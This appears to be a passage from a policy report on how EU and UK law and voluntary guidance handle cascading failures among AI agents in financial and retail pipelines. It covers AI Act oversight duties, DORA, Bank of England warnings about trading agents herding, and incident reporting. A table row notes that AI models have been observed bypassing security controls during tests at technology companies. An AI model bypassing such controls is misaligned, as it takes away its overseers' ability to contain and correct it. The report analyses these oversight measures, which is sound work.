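The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The retailer's refund pipeline probably isn't high-risk. If the payment firm also lets customers pay in instalments and uses AI to decide who qualifies, that system is. Three articles of the Act deal with limits and intervention:

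| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements | What it leaves open in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | The system's provider | People must be able to monitor the system, override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state | How to stop other companies' systems that have already acted on the output |
| 15, robustness | The system's provider | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with other systems | How to test several companies' systems together |
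| 26, deployers' duties | The organisation using the system | It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and give competent people the authority to oversee it | What to do about a partner's faulty system |

Article 15 also covers feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after their release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. The selling algorithm in the 2010 flash crash followed a fixed rule, so only the general duty of resilience would cover a similar loop in a high-risk system.

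Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think a system's use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A cascade that only wastes money might not meet that condition. The article also requires organisations to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would help investigators reconstruct a failure across several companies.

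These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, deals more directly with shared providers. It covers banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies, so it would apply to the payment firm if it held an EU licence, but not to the retailer or the manufacturer. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a financial company must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The company also needs a tested exit plan for services that support such a function.

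European supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical to finance, which allows them to inspect it and recommend changes. They can fine it for withholding information but can't directly order it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial companies to suspend their use of the service. Suspension could cause the disruption that supervisors want to prevent if those companies have no working substitute.

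Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, but by April 2026 it had not designated any. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Treasury was still gathering evidence. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complaining that the powers were "sitting unused". A Treasury minister expected the first decisions in 2026.

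### What financial authorities have observed

Financial authorities have warned repeatedly about AI agents, but many of their warnings describe events that could happen.

| Event | Observed or scenario? |
|---|---|
| Financial firms deploy AI agents | Observed, mostly to support decisions that people make |
| AI models bypass security controls during tests | Observed at technology companies |
| Many investors abandon similar positions at once | Observed among hedge funds in 2026, with no reported link to AI agents |
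| Trading agents react in unison and deepen a market fall | Scenario |
| A flaw in a widely used model makes many banks misjudge the same risk | Scenario |

In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the Bank of England committee that monitors risks to the whole financial system finds that firms had not yet adopted AI agents in a way that would threaten that system, but warns that the risk could grow quickly. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents. Most of these agents help people make decisions instead of acting alone, so this figure is compatible with the committee's finding. The survey describes only the firms that took part.

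Investors can act alike without AI. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, some hedge funds sold out of similar positions, and their net borrowing against British government bonds fell by £19 billion, or 21%. The market absorbed the selling, so similar behaviour doesn't always lead to a cascade.

The Bank of England has warned about common models since April 2025, when its *Financial Stability in Focus* raised the possibility of shared weaknesses in widely used models. In June 2026, Breeden said that trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that this might require new regulation, according to *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the committee examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous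 financial AI* (2026).

One firm can't detect this danger alone, because it is visible only in data from many firms. Suppose 100 firms each have a trading agent that sells on 10% of days. If the agents decide independently, 20 or more sell on the same day only about once in 500 days. If they run the same model and react identically, all 100 sell together on one day in ten. Each firm's own records look the same in both cases, with sales on 10% of days.

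The Bank is working with authorities abroad to simulate when trading agents would behave like a herd. The simulations could show which conditions are dangerous, but the results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, found in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI. Breeden writes that the Board's priorities for 2026 include sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI.

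Better failure reporting would help replace scenarios with evidence. Legal 500 reports that the Financial Conduct Authority will extend its rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has also called for better incident reporting and more testing of models before and after release, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst*.

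### What voluntary guidance adds

Voluntary guidance can cover pipelines that these laws don't, such as the retailer's. Reid and colleagues point companies to several guides for single agents, including Singapore's framework for agentic AI and advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in other countries. Their report extends this work to groups of agents and identifies who can apply each control. A company can use the report to decide which limits to set on its own and which to request in a contract.

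Technical standards could make those contracts easier to carry out. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which supports common protocols and research into agents' security and identity. If the retailer and the manufacturer used the same identity standard, the manufacturer's agent could verify who had sent a cancellation or a stop signal. It would still accept the mistaken kettle cancellation, because that came from the right sender.

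Reid and colleagues warn that vendors may adopt incompatible standards or implement the same standard differently. Either would make it harder for companies to connect their agents and for a customer to switch vendors in an emergency.

There is little evidence on whether following such guidance reduces cascades. Reid and colleagues suggest some controls that could "in principle" address each failure, but don't compare companies that use them with companies that don't. Experiments such as Xie and colleagues' test of a message filter support individual controls, but a company that follows a guide adopts many at once, and some may interfere with others.

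Comparing companies' incident records would be unreliable for now, because companies rarely publish the failures they catch internally. A company that follows the guidance carefully might also report more incidents because it detects more. A controlled trial would avoid these problems. Researchers could build matching pipelines that each cross several test companies, apply the guidance to half of the pipelines, and insert the same faults into all of them. They could then measure how many companies each fault reached and how long it took to stop. The trial could take place in the shared testing environments that Reid and colleagues already recommend, where several organisations can run their agents together.
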